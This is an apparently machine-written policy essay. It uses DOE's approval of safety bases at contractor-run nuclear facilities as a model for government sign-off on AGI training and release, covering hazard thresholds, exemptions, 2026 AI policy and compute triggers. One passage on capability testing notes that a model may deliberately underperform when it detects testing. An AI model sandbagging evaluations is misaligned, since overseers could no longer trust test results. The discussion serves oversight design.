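# Federal approval of safety bases at contractor-run nuclear facilities as a model for signing off AGI scaling and deployment

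## How contractor-run nuclear sites are governed, and what an AGI program on that pattern would be

The United States Department of Energy (DOE) owns laboratories, weapons plants and waste sites where people handle plutonium, enriched uranium and other radioactive material, and contractors run most of them. Before starting a new hazardous nuclear facility or making a major change to an existing one, a contractor must write down what could go wrong and which controls will prevent or limit the harm. That analysis and those controls form the facility's safety basis. A federal regulation bars the contractor from starting until DOE has approved the safety basis.

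Writers on AI policy and one congressional commission have proposed that the US government fund or own an effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Private companies would do the daily work. Someone would have to decide when a larger training run may begin (scaling) and when a finished model may be released to its users (deployment). The companies would know the systems best and have the most to gain from quick approval. DOE has relied on contractors in the same position since its founding in 1977, so its approval process gives designers of an AGI program a long record to learn from, including expensive mistakes.

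### Owner, operator and regulator

The arrangement goes back to the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. The Army owned the plants and paid for them, while DuPont built and ran the reactors at Hanford in Washington State and the University of California ran the laboratory at Los Alamos. The Army relied on companies and universities because they had the engineers and scientists it lacked. The Atomic Energy Commission kept the pattern after the war, and DOE inherited it. Officials call such a site "government-owned, contractor-operated".

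A company, university or consortium runs a site under a management and operating contract. DOE owns the land, the buildings and the nuclear material, sets the mission, reimburses the contractor's allowable costs and pays it a fee. The contractor employs nearly everyone who works there and decides how to do the work. UT-Battelle, a partnership of the University of Tennessee and the research organization Battelle, runs Oak Ridge National Laboratory on these terms. A DOE field office, much smaller than the contractor's workforce, oversees the contract. When the contractor changes, mainly the top management leaves, so DOE can dismiss an operator without losing the people who know the plant.

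The government also carries most of the financial risk. Under the Price-Anderson Act, DOE covers a contractor's liability to the public for a nuclear accident. Few firms would take the work without this protection, but it weakens one of the usual commercial reasons for caution, so contractors need another reason to be careful.

DOE is also the safety regulator. Commercial power reactors need a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent agency, but most DOE facilities do not. The law firm Orrick's *Proposed NRC Rule Leverages DOE and DOW Authorizations for More Efficient Licensing* (2026) explains that DOE may authorize a reactor that a company operates "under contract with and for the account of" the department, but not one that serves an electric utility's system for industrial or commercial purposes.

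Congress has given the NRC authority over particular projects, including the proposed waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada and a planned plant for turning plutonium into commercial reactor fuel, even though the plant was to operate under a DOE contract. The Office of the President approves the launch safety analysis for nuclear power systems that go into space. DOE excluded all these activities from its own approval rule to the extent that another body judged them. A government-owned AGI program could likewise have more than one approver. Congress could assign one facility to an outside regulator and leave the most serious decisions with the White House.

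For everything else, the department that wants the product also decides whether making it is safe enough. A serious argument for this is that an owner knows the plant from years of experience and can inspect any room, read any classified document and cut off funding. The argument against it is that a department under pressure to deliver plutonium parts, test results, or an AI model ahead of a rival state will also feel that pressure when it reviews safety. Congress has left this conflict of interest in place and created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent agency that can advise DOE but cannot order changes.

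### How approval came to be written into law

For some forty years the weapons sites largely regulated themselves. The Atomic Energy Commission and its successors set safety requirements in internal directives, secrecy kept most outsiders away, and production came first. Confidence in this arrangement collapsed within about three years. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, critics pointed out that Hanford's N Reactor, like Chernobyl's, used graphite to slow its neutrons and lacked a modern containment building. DOE shut it down in January 1987, and it never made plutonium again. In August 1988 operators at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina kept trying to restart a reactor that was not behaving as their calculations predicted, and DOE soon had all the site's production reactors out of service. In June 1989 agents of the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency searched Rocky Flats,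 the plant near Denver where Rockwell International made plutonium parts for bombs. Rockwell later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million.

Congress had already passed the Price-Anderson Amendments Act of 1988, which renewed the liability cover and, in return, exposed contractors to civil and criminal penalties for breaking DOE's nuclear safety requirements. The penalties depended on enforceable rules, which took much longer. According to the preamble to the interim rule, the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Safety Management* (2000), DOE proposed two sets of regulations in December 1991, one on enforcement procedure (Part 820) and one on the substance of nuclear safety (Part 830). It finished the procedural part in August 1993 and a section on quality assurance in April 1994. The rest stalled, and in August 1995 the department reopened the comment period and asked,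 among other things, whether the rules should have a threshold below which they would not apply.

In June 1999 the General Accounting Office, the auditing arm of Congress, told the Department of Energy (DOE) to finish issuing enforceable rules on important nuclear safety requirements without further delay. DOE issued an interim final rule on 10 October 2000, which added the safety basis requirements. More than 30 parties, most of them DOE contractors, responded during the 30-day comment period. On 10 January 2001 DOE made minor changes and published the final rule, *Nuclear Safety Management* (2001), which took effect that February.

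Twelve years passed between the statute and the finished rule. The sites still had safety analyses in the meantime, because DOE already had internal orders on safety analysis reports and on technical safety requirements, the binding operating limits that follow from such an analysis. The new regulation deliberately kept close to the orders' vocabulary and mostly turned existing practice into law. An AGI program would have less existing practice to codify, and the experience of the 1990s suggests that rules begun after the program starts may not be ready in time to govern its important decisions.

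The first version of Part 830 applied only to activities at a nuclear facility. The new version covered anything that could affect a facility's safety, wherever it happened, so it included designers, welders, and makers of pumps and valves. Contractors objected, and some suggested a dollar threshold for purchases or an exemption for ordinary commercial goods. The Department of Energy refused, arguing that a cheap part can matter as much to safety as a costly one. An AGI program that copied the rule would face the same dispute over cloud providers, data suppliers, and firms that build testing tools.

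The other choice was to bring secret work under the rule. DOE's earlier version of Part 830 had exempted the program for nuclear explosives and weapons safety because the department feared conflicts with the separate safety rules for weapons. By 2000 it had found methods that would satisfy both sets of rules, and it deleted the exemption. Operations on nuclear explosives, which are among the most sensitive work the government does, have needed an approved safety basis since then. This is useful evidence against the claim that a program of high national importance is too secret for a formal sign-off, though it doesn't show how well the reviews work.

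### The rule and the steps around it

The key rule is in section 830.207 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It applies to new facilities in hazard categories 1, 2 and 3, with 1 the most hazardous, and to major modifications of existing ones. Under the current text, eCFR's *DOE approval of safety basis*, "a contractor may not begin operation of the facility or modification" before "the issuance of a safety evaluation report in which DOE approves the safety basis". DOE uses this report to record its review and give its approval, with or without conditions.

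The wording places the duty on the contractor, which cannot begin until DOE has issued its report. Silence from DOE does not count as consent, and the text sets no deadline after which a slow review becomes an approval. A second paragraph requires contractors at facilities that are already running to keep working under the approved safety basis while DOE considers an updated one. A delay therefore leaves the old limits in place and keeps the contractor from making the improvement it wanted.

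The whole process, of which section 830.207 is the hinge, runs in this order:

1. The contractor works out the facility's hazard category, which decides whether the safety basis rules apply.
2. For a new facility or major modification, it writes a preliminary safety analysis so that it and DOE agree on the design early in construction.
3. It writes the documented safety analysis, an account of the hazards, the possible accidents and the controls against them.
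4. It draws from that analysis the technical safety requirements, which fix operating limits, equipment conditions and tests.
5. Federal staff review the package, and the safety basis approval authority, an official to whom DOE has delegated the power, signs the safety evaluation report.
6. A readiness review checks on site that people, procedures and equipment match the approved documents, and the startup approval authority then gives permission to start.
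7. During operation the contractor tests each change or discovery for an unreviewed safety question, meaning something outside what DOE approved, and returns for approval if it finds one.
8. DOE enforces the requirements through penalties and contract terms, with the Safety Board looking on.

A facility needs two separate permissions, one for the written case and another for the facility as it actually stands. Approval also applies to *operation*, on the assumption that the building is harmless until nuclear material arrives. That assumption is weaker for an AI model, which may do damage during training or testing, well before anyone calls it operational. The nearest nuclear counterpart to approving a training run may be the preliminary analysis in the second step, which comes while the design can still change.

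### Regulation, order and contract

Section 830.207 is a regulation with the force of law. To change it, DOE must ordinarily publish a proposal in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal, invite comments and answer the main ones before the change takes effect. DOE followed this course in January 2026 with its notice *Worker Safety and Health Requirements To Support Reform of Nuclear Reactor Testing* (2026), which proposed loosening the worker safety rules in Part 851 to speed up reactor testing.

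A DOE order is an internal directive that the department can issue, rewrite or cancel without public notice, as it did with many orders in 2025 and 2026. An order binds a contractor when the contract incorporates it. DOE may fine a contractor for breaching the nuclear safety regulations. If a breach involves only contract terms and has no bearing on nuclear safety, the department uses contract remedies instead, such as reducing the contractor's fee.

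In developing Part 830, DOE divided its requirements between regulations and orders that contracts could adopt. Of the nine topics in the 1991 proposal, quality assurance, safety analyses, technical safety requirements and unreviewed safety questions became regulation in their own right. Training, maintenance and conduct of operations got no separate sections because the department expected each facility's safety analysis to establish what was necessary there. The reporting of defects and incidents stayed in an order. An official could therefore relax incident reporting quietly, but would have to propose in public that contractors be allowed to start without approval.

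Public notice slows a rule change but does not prevent it. An agency may skip notice for good cause, and the October 2000 rule was an "interim final" one, due to take effect within about two months unless comments persuaded DOE to change it. Even so, the difference between a regulation and a more easily revised document matters a great deal for a technology whose methods go stale within months. A sensible AGI program would put the prohibition itself in statute or regulation, where an administration in a hurry could not easily change it, and leave the methods of testing and analysis in documents that technical staff can revise. Part 830 does roughly this by requiring a safety analysis and citing separate DOE standards as acceptable ways to write one.

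### A contractor-run AGI program

From here on, a "contractor-run AGI program" means a government-funded or government-owned effort to build AGI in which private companies or laboratories do the daily work under contract. A "sign-off" is a federal official's written approval, required before a defined step in training or using a model can begin.

The best-known sketch of a government AGI project is *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He predicts that the US government will be running some form of AGI project by about 2027 or 2028, because a startup cannot guard or control such a technology. He compares the likely arrangement to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. AI laboratories and cloud providers would join the government in a venture through defense contracts, and the core researchers would move into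 a secure facility. Final decisions would pass from company executives to a government chain of command. Aschenbrenner gives little detail on who in that chain could refuse a training run on safety grounds, or what documents that person would need to see before deciding.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, came closer to an official proposal. Its November 2024 annual report recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI, with priority for the project's supplies and multiyear contracting authority so that the executive branch could fund leading AI, cloud and data center companies. The recommendation focused on speed and money and did not specify who would decide on scaling or deployment. Read literally, it would recreate the wartime model's government ownership or funding without the safety approval that was not added until 2001.

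In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, jointly controlled by its member states, which would be the only body in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Everyone else would have to stop at a set limit. Public authorities would decide on scaling from the outset, but the consortium would also be the developer. It would have no contractor to check, so it would need to separate the people who build from the people who approve. The same difficulty arises under DOE's regulation, which covers facilities that the government operates as well as those it contracts out.

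None of the three has a provision as specific as section 830.207. This matters because federal law reserves the functions most closely tied to the public interest for government employees. Deciding to train or deploy a system that could affect national security, or the lives of people who never agreed to the risk, is arguably one of those functions, because it exposes the public to danger on the government's authority. If so, a contractor may write the safety case, the structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use, but a government official must make the decision and answer for it.

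At a DOE site the government owns the reactor, the plutonium and the building around them, whereas AI companies own their models and code, and own or rent their data centers. Unless the government bought or built its own models and data centers for an AGI program, it could withhold approval only for work it paid for, and only while the contract lasted. The threat to replace the operator would also be weaker, because the people who understand a model work for the company that made it and would have no reason to stay when the contract moved to another firm. But as a customer, the government can require sign-off in the contract without needing the general power to license AI that it now lacks.

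### Who decides in the United States today

As of early December 2026, developers decide for themselves whether to train or release a frontier model (a general-purpose model at or near the limit of current capability), because no federal statute requires them to get approval first. The main federal instrument is the White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026). It directs federal agencies to build a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out or assist cyberattacks, and it directs the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

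All of that is voluntary. Section 3(c) of the order withholds authority for any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". An analysis in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued in June that the president could not have imposed such a requirement anyway without authority from an existing statute or a new one, and that courts would quickly stop an attempt to do so without that authority.

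In practice, the government has gone further than the order's text. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the public lost access to them. Two weeks later, OpenAI restricted the launch of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request, and within hours Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department cleared GPT-5.6 for wide release in July, ending a preview for about 20 vetted partners.

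Whether this amounts to licensing is disputed. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that it does, because the government sets the standard, chooses who gets early access and decides when the public may follow. The White House rejects that description, and one of its officials told CNBC that it does not provide approvals for private AI releases. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) includes that statement, but also two sources' account of the administration choosing which companies could use the newest models. The center is an advocacy group and a persistent critic of this administration, so its claims about likely abuse deserve some skepticism. Its central point still holds, because export controls are binding law, and after every developer saw how they affected Anthropic, a request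 from the same government is hard to treat as optional.

Current practice lacks nearly everything that lets an outsider check the approval of a DOE safety basis. The administration finalized its voluntary framework in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The framework was still secret in mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed the models it covers among the points that remained unclear. No public rule names the approving official, specifies the evidence a developer must submit, or requires anyone to record the reasons for a decision. The reviewers' independence is also uncertain. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's AI center, nominally an independent division, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.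 These federal steps concern access and release, and companies still decide whether to begin a larger training run.

Separately, six companies signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities in September, built around independent audits and internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described it as a continuation of the self-regulatory approach. Each company has since agreed to form an internal safety monitoring team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to aim for a meeting of an independent board committee that will review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, noted that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors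 have no deadline for finishing. A DOE contractor also has internal reviewers, but it cannot start work on their approval alone.

### Bills that would require approval

One bill would give the job to DOE itself. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025. It would have the Secretary of Energy set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program, mandatory for developers. The bill's central prohibition would bar deployment to consumers in interstate or foreign commerce until the model meets its safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). DOE would have 90 days from enactment to establish the program, and violations would carry penalties of at least $1 million a day, according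 to the bill tracker Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The tracker's latest recorded action was the bill's referral to the Senate commerce committee on the day it was introduced.

The newer bills, none of which Congress has enacted, take other approaches. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI firms, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Three further bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026) compared them at the start of December. The Ban Superintelligence Act would set up a Department of Artificial Intelligence (Wilkins, November 2026, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train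 AI Models*).

| Bill | Who would judge | What would need permission, or could be stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | DOE | Deployment, until the model meets the safety criteria |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Release of a model that the Commerce Secretary finds unacceptably dangerous; growth in capabilities or development inputs beyond set bounds |
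| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations under a Commerce regulator | Every release of an advanced model, which would need prior approval |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organizations under a Commerce regulator | Models that the government finds dangerous, without binding federal safety standards |
| Ban Superintelligence Act | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Work on "advanced" AI, as the department's secretary defines it |

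The MONITOR Act comes closest to section 830.207 in form, since no model could be released without prior approval. The FRONTIER Act instead gives the government a power to block, so the government must notice the danger and act in time, and a model goes through by default if the reviewer is late or understaffed. The SAFE AI Act applies earlier than either bill, since its limits on the growth of capabilities could govern scaling before a finished model exists. Hashim and colleagues judged it the strongest of the three Commerce bills and thought its timetable was the main weakness. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would wait 18 months. That is much shorter than the twelve years DOE took, but long enough for developers to train and release several generations of models.

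## Deciding which activities need federal approval

A contractor works out its facility's hazard category by comparing the amount of radioactive material in the building with a table of threshold quantities. A facility below the lowest threshold needs no approved safety basis, because it is not subject to Subpart B of the regulation, which contains all the safety basis requirements.

In Part 830, the Department of Energy exempts some activities regardless of how much radioactive material they involve, including the Navy's reactor program, shipments regulated by the Department of Transportation, particle accelerators, and incidental uses such as X-ray machines and the small sources that technicians use to check instruments.

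### From grams to a category

The categories describe how far the harm from an accident could reach. An accident at a category 1 facility could cause significant harm beyond the site boundary. In practice, this category covers reactors with a thermal power of at least 20 megawatts and any other facility that a senior DOE official assigns to it. An accident at a category 2 facility could cause significant harm across the site, and one at a category 3 facility could do so only close by.

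The current standard, DOE (2018), sets category 2 and 3 thresholds for each radioactive isotope. The category 2 threshold is the quantity whose release would give 1 rem, a unit of radiation dose, to a person just under 300 meters away. The category 3 threshold is the quantity that would give 10 rem to a person 30 meters away. The usual annual limit for a radiation worker is 5 rem. The calculation assumes that only part of the material gets into the air. For category 2, that part is one thousandth for most solids, powders and liquids.

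When a building holds several isotopes, the contractor divides the quantity of each (Q) by its threshold (T) and adds the results:

Q₁/T₁ + Q₂/T₂ + … ≥ 1

If the sum reaches 1, the facility is in the category. For example, a laboratory might hold 20 grams of plutonium-239 and half a gram of americium-241. The category 3 thresholds for these isotopes are 38.2 grams and 0.835 grams, so the ratios are 0.52 and 0.60. Neither isotope alone would bring the laboratory under the rule, but their ratios add up to 1.12, which makes it a category 3 facility. Against the category 2 thresholds, the sum is only about 0.04.

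Plutonium-239 and some uranium isotopes can also sustain a chain reaction. A facility that holds more than a set mass of them starts in category 2 regardless of its sum of ratios, unless the contractor can show that a chain reaction cannot happen there.

This first calculation is a quick screen that ignores the material's form and location, but a final categorization can account for both. For instance, plutonium escapes less easily as a solid block than as a powder, so the contractor may argue for a higher threshold. DOE must approve any downgrade that takes a facility below category 3.

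### What it took to raise one building's limit

The plutonium-239 thresholds have changed a good deal since DOE's 1992 version of the standard, which listed a category 3 threshold of 8.4 grams. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE that runs the weapons program, issued its own thresholds in 2011 and revised them in 2014.

| Document | Category 3 begins at | Category 2 begins at |
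|---|---|---|
| DOE standard of 1992 | 8.4 g | 900 g |
| NNSA directive of 2011, revised 2014 | 38.6 g | about 2,600 g |
| DOE standard of 2018 | 38.2 g | 1,090 g |

*Plutonium-239 thresholds. The category 2 figures apply only where a chain reaction is impossible.*

The Radiological Laboratory/Utility/Office Building (RLUOB) at Los Alamos has operated under both the old and the new figures. Chemists there analyze small samples for the neighboring plant, which makes plutonium cores for nuclear weapons. *TA-55 building entrusted with more plutonium capability* (Lunn, 2023), an article for the laboratory, gives the 2014 limit for the whole building as 8.4 grams of plutonium-239 equivalent. This unit converts other isotopes into the amount of plutonium-239 with the same hazard. That limit was the 1992 threshold for category 3, and it kept the building outside the safety basis rules.

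The limit then rose to 38.6 grams, so the laboratory could hold more than four times as much plutonium as before without needing an approved safety basis. NNSA attributed the increase to new estimates of the dose that plutonium delivers and of how much escapes in an accident.

The next increase, to 400 grams, moved the building into category 3 and required far more work. NNSA first completed an environmental assessment and issued a *Finding of No Significant Impact*. Defense Daily reported that the agency's fiscal 2019 budget request estimated the cost of recategorization at $210 million to $340 million, and that the extra enclosures and equipment would take eight to ten years. The Los Alamos Study Group, a local organization critical of the laboratory's weapons work, listed recategorization at $339 million, separate from a $633 million project to install equipment (LASG 2018).

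According to Lunn, the laboratory significantly changed the safety basis, wrote or revised nearly 200 procedures in a year and a half, more than doubled the operations staff and went through several readiness reviews. NNSA gave its final approval on 7 February 2023. Much of the new laboratory space had been unused until then because the building could not hold enough material for the work.

The first increase needed a new calculation, while the second took years of work and hundreds of millions of dollars, some of which paid for capacity as well as safety. Any contractor facing that expense has good reason to look for a new calculation first.

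### Losing coverage without a refusal

#### Revised thresholds

New science can justify raising a threshold, but DOE had several sets of thresholds in use at once, and some of the changes had a weak basis. In January 2021, the acting chairman of the Safety Board sent DOE a staff review of the three categorization documents that contractors could use (Summers, 2021).

The 1992 thresholds for category 3 were based on the stricter of two dose limits, 10 rem to the whole body or 100 rem to any one organ. For plutonium, the limit for bone was stricter. But the text of the 1992 standard mentioned only the whole-body limit. When DOE and NNSA later recalculated the thresholds from that text, they left out the organ limit, and the thresholds for many isotopes rose. The omission in the 1992 text thus appears to have changed what a federal safety rule covers.

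The reviewers objected most strongly to NNSA's category 2 thresholds. DOE's standards assume that people inhale the chemical form that gives the highest dose, whereas NNSA assumed a default form. As a result, NNSA's threshold for plutonium-239 was 140 percent higher than DOE's. A facility with 2,000 grams of plutonium-239 and no possibility of a chain reaction would be in category 2 under DOE's standard but category 3 under NNSA's directive, and the regulation permits a simplified hazard analysis for category 3. Summers advised DOE to stop using the directive.

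None of this required a change to the regulation. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety basis* (2020) requires contractors to categorize a facility "consistent with DOE-STD-1027-92". DOE interprets "consistent with" as allowing any document it judges to use the same basic method. In February 2020 the Safety Board recommended that DOE amend the regulation to require a single version. The regulation still cited the 1992 standard in February 2026. The Board's July 2026 report to Congress, DNFSB (2026), lists actions that DOE had promised in response to the recommendation but not delivered. Meanwhile, DOE's Office of Nuclear Energy has approved its own version of the standard, DOE (2025).

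The threshold determines who must obey an AI program's prohibition, even though it looks like a technical detail. This qualifies the advice to put the prohibition in law and leave the technical methods in documents that staff can revise. If officials can raise the threshold without public notice, they can exempt a contractor from the prohibition without amending the law. Congress or the regulator could let technical staff lower an AI threshold quickly but require a public rulemaking to raise it.

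#### Segments and exclusions

A contractor can also divide a facility into segments and categorize each one separately. Two buildings with 30 grams of plutonium-239 each are in category 3 if they count as one facility, because their combined 60 grams is 1.57 times the 38.2-gram threshold. If they count as separate segments, each holds only 0.79 times the threshold, and neither needs an approved safety basis.

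Assessing two structures separately is reasonable if no accident could involve both. For the initial screen, DOE therefore requires physical separation, no shared ventilation system or process piping, and proof that a fire in one structure could not cause the other to fail. EFCOG's contractor-written guide, *Repurposing and Downgrading of Existing Hazard Category 1, 2, and 3*, presents lowering a facility's hazard category as a way to match the rigor of operations to the actual hazard.

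Contractors may also leave some material out of the sum, including qualifying sealed radioactive sources and material in certified accident-resistant shipping packages. The exclusion assumes that the containers would survive an accident at the facility. But if leaving this material out puts the facility below category 3 in the first calculation, the standard does not call for a final categorization, and the assumption may go untested.

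A facility below category 3 also has no unreviewed safety question process, so it is unclear what a contractor should do when new information suggests the original category was wrong. Summers said the lack of guidance delayed an answer to this question at a liquid waste facility at Hanford and a former one at Los Alamos.

#### Exemptions at Pantex

An exemption removes a facility from the rule even when its quantities are far above the thresholds. DOE's procedural rules allow an exemption if it presents no undue risk, special circumstances justify it, and it meets certain other conditions. NNSA recently granted two permanent exemptions from Subpart B at Pantex, the Texas plant where the contractor PanTeXas Deterrence assembles and dismantles nuclear weapons.

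One exemption covers the Material Staging Capability, a planned facility for holding weapons and nuclear material. Pantex already stages plutonium cores, other nuclear materials, and nuclear weapons and components, according to NNSA (2026). The other exemption covers all existing facilities in the Zone 4 Material Access Area, a secure area where workers store and move nuclear explosives.

NNSA's field office endorsed the contractor's request for the second exemption in the week covered by DNFSB's *Pantex Plant Activity Report for Week Ending March 13, 2026* (2026). The approval arrived two weeks later, according to DNFSB's *Pantex Plant Activity Report for Week Ending March 27, 2026* (2026), while the field office and the contractor were still working out how to document and control the hazards.

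The exemption took effect immediately. DNFSB's *Pantex Plant Resident Inspectors Activity Report for Week Ending May 15, 2026* (2026) quotes the field office's memo, which relieved the contractor of the technical safety requirements and the unreviewed safety question process. Managers told the inspectors that most existing programs would continue until the contractor developed changes. But the contractor will no longer declare violations of the technical safety requirements in this area or report that the safety analysis may be inadequate, so declared violations will fall whether or not the work has become safer.

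DOE's explosives safety standard still requires a hazard analysis. Pantex had relied on its documented safety analysis to meet that requirement and will need a separate hazard analysis if it retires that document. DNFSB's *Pantex Plant Resident Inspectors Activity Report for Week Ending April 10, 2026* (2026) says that a resident inspector looked at some of the exempted buildings and found limited cracking in the concrete and no excess combustible material. It was unclear whether the contractor would have to continue the engineering inspections that the resident inspector had observed.

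NNSA may have a good case for the exemptions. Weapons in storage are exposed to fewer accidents than weapons that technicians are taking apart, and the inspectors' reports describe the work in the area as "non-intrusive". But outsiders cannot check NNSA's reasoning. The Safety Board asked for the technical reviews behind both exemptions by 8 May 2026. On 2 June NNSA refused, saying the documents were "intended strictly for internal purposes". This was one of eight explicit refusals that the Board reported for the first half of the year.

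DOE deliberately brought nuclear explosive operations under Part 830 in 2000, and the exemptions reverse part of that decision. An AGI program will face similar requests to exempt its most sensitive or urgent projects. It could require officials to send the technical case for an exemption to an outside reviewer before the exemption takes effect.

### What could trigger approval for AI

#### Training compute

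Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the closest AI counterpart to grams of plutonium. A developer can estimate it before a run begins, and an inspector can check it against the hardware used and how long it ran. A common way to estimate it is to multiply the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, then multiply by six. A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training data would need about 10²⁶ operations.

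Three laws already use compute in this way.

| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations creates a presumption of "systemic risk" | Notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | Duties began in August 2025; the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning; the heaviest duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report critical incidents | In force since January 2026 |
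| New York's RAISE Act | After amendment, close to California's | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Signed in December 2025; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

None of these laws requires a developer to wait for approval. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The Senate draft that would override state AI laws could remove the California and New York thresholds too.

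A gram of plutonium is as dangerous today as it was in 1992, but developers get more capability from the same amount of compute every year because they find better training methods. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI trends, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had been halving about every eight months. At that pace, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about an eighth as much in two years, and a model with that capability would fall below a threshold fixed at 10²⁶. The European Commission has some protection against this because it can adjust its threshold and designate models below it.

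Distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, weakens the trigger further. The new model acquires some of the stronger model's abilities without repeating the training that produced them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described fine-tuning an open model of about 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with its much larger R1 model. The fine-tuned model solved 72.6 percent of the problems on a difficult mathematics exam. When DeepSeek instead gave the same starting model extensive reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), it reached 47 percent. The open model's original training took roughly 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations by the six-operation rule, and distillation probably added about a thousandth as many.

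Legislators have tried to cover distilled models. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million. The EU counts the compute a developer spends generating synthetic training data, but this can be a tiny fraction of the compute used to train the stronger model. A contractor-run program could require approval for any model distilled from one that had needed approval, whatever the cost. It would also need a counterpart to DOE's test for segments, so that a contractor could not split one large run into several small ones and merge the resulting models.

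A developer can also make a finished model more capable by using more compute each time it runs, so that it can reason for longer or produce many answers and select the best. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's o3 model on visual puzzles in December 2024, its score rose from 75.7 to 87.5 percent with about 172 times as much compute per puzzle and the same training compute. An approval based on training compute alone would not limit how much compute the operator could later use to run the model.

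#### Measured capability

Regulators could instead require approval when a model can do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a pathogen or break into a well-defended network. This criterion is more closely tied to the hazard and would cover a small distilled model with such a capability. The executive order of June 2026 takes this approach for cyberattacks.

A capability trigger cannot by itself control the start of a training run, because nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists. Test results also depend on how hard the testers try. A weak prompt or missing tools can make a capable model look harmless, and a model may deliberately underperform if it detects that it is being tested. A contractor that runs its own tests has little incentive to find a result that would stop its work.

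DOE uses a quick screen followed by a fuller analysis. An AI program could similarly use planned compute to identify which runs need early approval, then use capability tests to raise or lower the level of scrutiny. The Safety Board's staff found that DOE's 1992 standard explained how to lower a facility's category when its conditions were safer than assumed, but not how to raise the category of a facility that started in category 3 or below. An AI program should avoid this flaw by testing at least some models below the compute threshold, because a model distilled with little compute would otherwise pass the screen in the same way.

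#### Events

Compute and capability identify which models need approval. The rule must also name the event that cannot go ahead without it.

- **Starting a training run** is the earliest point, when stopping costs least but reviewers have only forecasts and results from smaller models.
- **Giving a model internal access** means letting it work on the developer's own code, experiments or computer systems. Reviewers can test the model by then, but it has not yet reached the public.
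- **Releasing the model** gives reviewers the most evidence. It is also the latest point, when the developer has spent the money and customers are waiting.

Existing laws concentrate on release, but California's SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. An AGI program would have more reason than most to control internal access, because its most capable models might be used for months, by the contractor for research or by the government on classified networks, without ever going on sale.

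Contractors could define an event narrowly, as they can a facility, by describing a new run as a continuation of an approved one or a release as a preview. A rule that defined release as availability to the general public would not have covered OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6. Counting any use outside the testing team as a release would have covered the preview and any earlier use by OpenAI's other staff.

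## Writing the safety analysis

The contractor for a category 1, 2 or 3 facility must write a documented safety analysis. Section 830.204 of the U.S. Department of Energy's nuclear safety rule lists the contents. The contractor describes the facility and the work, identifies natural and man-made hazards, and evaluates normal, abnormal and accident conditions. It then derives the controls and shows that they are adequate. It must also describe its safety programs, such as those for training, maintenance and fire protection, and, where there is enough fissionable material for an accidental chain reaction, its program for preventing one.

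A contractor may propose its own method for DOE to approve or use one that DOE already accepts. For most facilities other than reactors, the accepted method is in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Preparation of Nonreactor Nuclear Facility Documented Safety Analysis* (2014), technical standard DOE-STD-3009. Under the rule's appendix, which FindLaw reproduces as of January 2025, a simple, low-hazard facility may need only a short qualitative analysis, while a complex, dangerous facility needs an elaborate, more quantitative analysis.

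### From hazards to design basis accidents

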